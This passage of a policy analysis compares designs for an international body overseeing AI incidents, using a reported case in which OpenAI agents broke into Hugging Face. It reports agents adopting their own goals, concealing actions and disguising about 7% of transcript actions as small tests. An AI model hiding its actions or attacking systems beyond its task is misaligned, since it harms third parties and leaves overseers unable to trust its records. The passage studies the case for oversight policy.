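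Experts disagreed about what kind of failure this was. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI thought the immediate lesson was about neglected cybersecurity, but it was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, objected that the Panel had treated corporate misbehaviour as a technical mystery and sidelined liability. In effect, the Panel described a problem for the safety mission, while its critics described one for the security mission. The incident would therefore have been hard to classify under a transfer rule that sorted incidents into accidents and violations.

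### The same incident under three designs

The following table is based on three conditions that did not hold as of July 2026: a treaty required its members to contain such agents, the United States had joined it, and developers could report directly to an international body. All the entries are suppositions drawn from the incentives that each design creates.

| | One staff for both missions | One agency with a firewall | Two bodies with a transfer rule |
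|---|---|---|---|
| Who is told | Officials who advise developers and also draft accusations | The safety department; the head sees a summary without names | The safety body |
| How soon others are warned | Within a day or so of a report | Two or three days, after staff remove the names | Two or three days, or longer if the bodies must agree on the wording |
| What enforcers learn | Everything, including the missed warning signs | The general warning and whatever becomes public | The same, plus anything Hugging Face tells them directly |
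| Would the developer report next time, if no outsider knew? | Probably not | Perhaps, if it trusts the head | Perhaps, and a little more readily |

The designs differ most on 4 July. OpenAI knew then that its agents had misbehaved, but no outsider had complained, so silence would have carried little risk. A general warning within two or three days would have reached other companies before the attack on Hugging Face. It might have persuaded some of them to tighten their defences, though it probably would not have identified Hugging Face as the target. The single staff could have sent this warning fastest, but was the least likely to receive OpenAI's report.

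The choice of design mattered much less by 16 July, because Hugging Face had found the intruder and inspectors in any of the three designs could have started from its announcement. OpenAI would then have had good reason to report, since someone was likely to trace the attack to it. The firewall and the transfer rule might still have made OpenAI's report more candid, especially about the signs it had missed.

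If OpenAI had reported to a separate safety body and Hugging Face to the inspectors, the two bodies would have had trouble connecting the reports. Even in direct contact, the companies took four days to realise that they were dealing with the same incident. A single staff with both reports might have seen it within hours. Separate bodies would need a way to compare technical traces without exchanging names, and somebody would have to build it before an incident.

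Keeping inspectors away from engineers could also harm an innocent developer. Wijk and colleagues estimated that about 7% of the transcripts they studied contained actions that the agents had disguised, apparently as small tests. An inspector who found a false record and had no engineer to explain it might conclude that the developer had tampered with its logs. The developer would then probably be glad to consent to a transfer.

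None of the designs would have protected OpenAI from enforcers outside the treaty. California's attorney general subpoenaed the company over incidents involving its models, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. In November the attorney general sued, blaming a lack of safeguards for the break-in, as LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reported. A developer deciding whether to confide in an international body would want to know whether a court at home could demand the report. The treaty would therefore have to make members protect such reports, as aviation's rules protect witness statements. Critics like Tucker and colleagues might see this as one more way for companies to avoid liability. A fair compromise would protect the report but not the facts behind it, so a court could still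 demand the company's own logs.

OpenAI's conduct is mildly encouraging. It let outside researchers in, published a technical report and asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). 80,000 Hours noted that two other AI companies also made disclosures. But this openness came after Hugging Face had gone public and before California sued, so we can infer little from it about what a company will do when it alone knows about an incident and has seen what happened to OpenAI.

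### Would a rival state believe in the firewall?

A firewall protects candour only if outsiders trust it. Suppose a Chinese developer has a similar accident, and its government must decide whether to tell an agency whose inspectors include Americans. The government can read the agency's rules, but it can't see whether the staff follow them. Its best first-hand evidence is where the inspectors go after a report.

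Suppose, for illustration, that inspectors visit China in 20% of quarters when no report has leaked, and that a leaked report raises the chance of a visit to 60%. If Beijing initially puts the chance of a leak at 50%, a visit soon after a report raises its estimate to 75%, while a quarter with no visit lowers it to 33%. After four reports, each followed by a quarter with no visit, the estimate would be about 6%. So Beijing could come to trust the firewall fairly quickly if any leak would change the chance of a visit this much.

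A careful agency would use leaked reports more sparingly. If a leak raised the chance of a visit only from 20% to 25%, Beijing's estimate would start at 50% and rise to 56% after a visit or fall to 48% after a quarter without one. It would therefore take many years of good behaviour to prove much.

Members could make the firewall easier to check by giving inspectors less choice over which sites they visit. If a public lottery picked most of the sites, a leaked report could not influence those picks, and Beijing could watch the draw. Inspectors would still need to make some visits on suspicion, and an auditor would confirm the source of each suspicion. A rival would then mostly distrust the visits made on suspicion, which are also the most likely to catch cheating.

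Beijing might not trust the auditor either. OpenAI showed METR and Redwood more than a thousand transcripts, but it had agreed to give them access, and it kept some information about the main model's training and use out of their report. A rival government would have to take the researchers' word about what was missing. An auditing team with members from both countries would be more convincing. It could examine the record of who had opened each report without reading the reports, so neither side would learn the other's secrets.

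Even an honest agency could lose reports to a spy. Belfield noted in 2024 that no AI company's security was likely to stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees, let alone a leading state. An agency holding every developer's frankest reports in one place would be at least as tempting a target, and Russian intelligence has already tried to hack the OPCW. This is another reason to keep the full reports in their own countries, as aviation does, though the agency would then find it harder to tell whether a report was complete.

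With two separate bodies, Beijing could protect itself without having to trust a firewall, although it could not see inside them any better than inside one agency. It could join the safety body, keep the inspectors out, and share only what it would not mind the inspectors reading. Ho and colleagues thought that monitoring would be highly difficult across major geopolitical divides but that the major powers could share an interest in the safety of advanced systems. Even so, a rival's first reports would probably be cautious and cover incidents that others already knew about.
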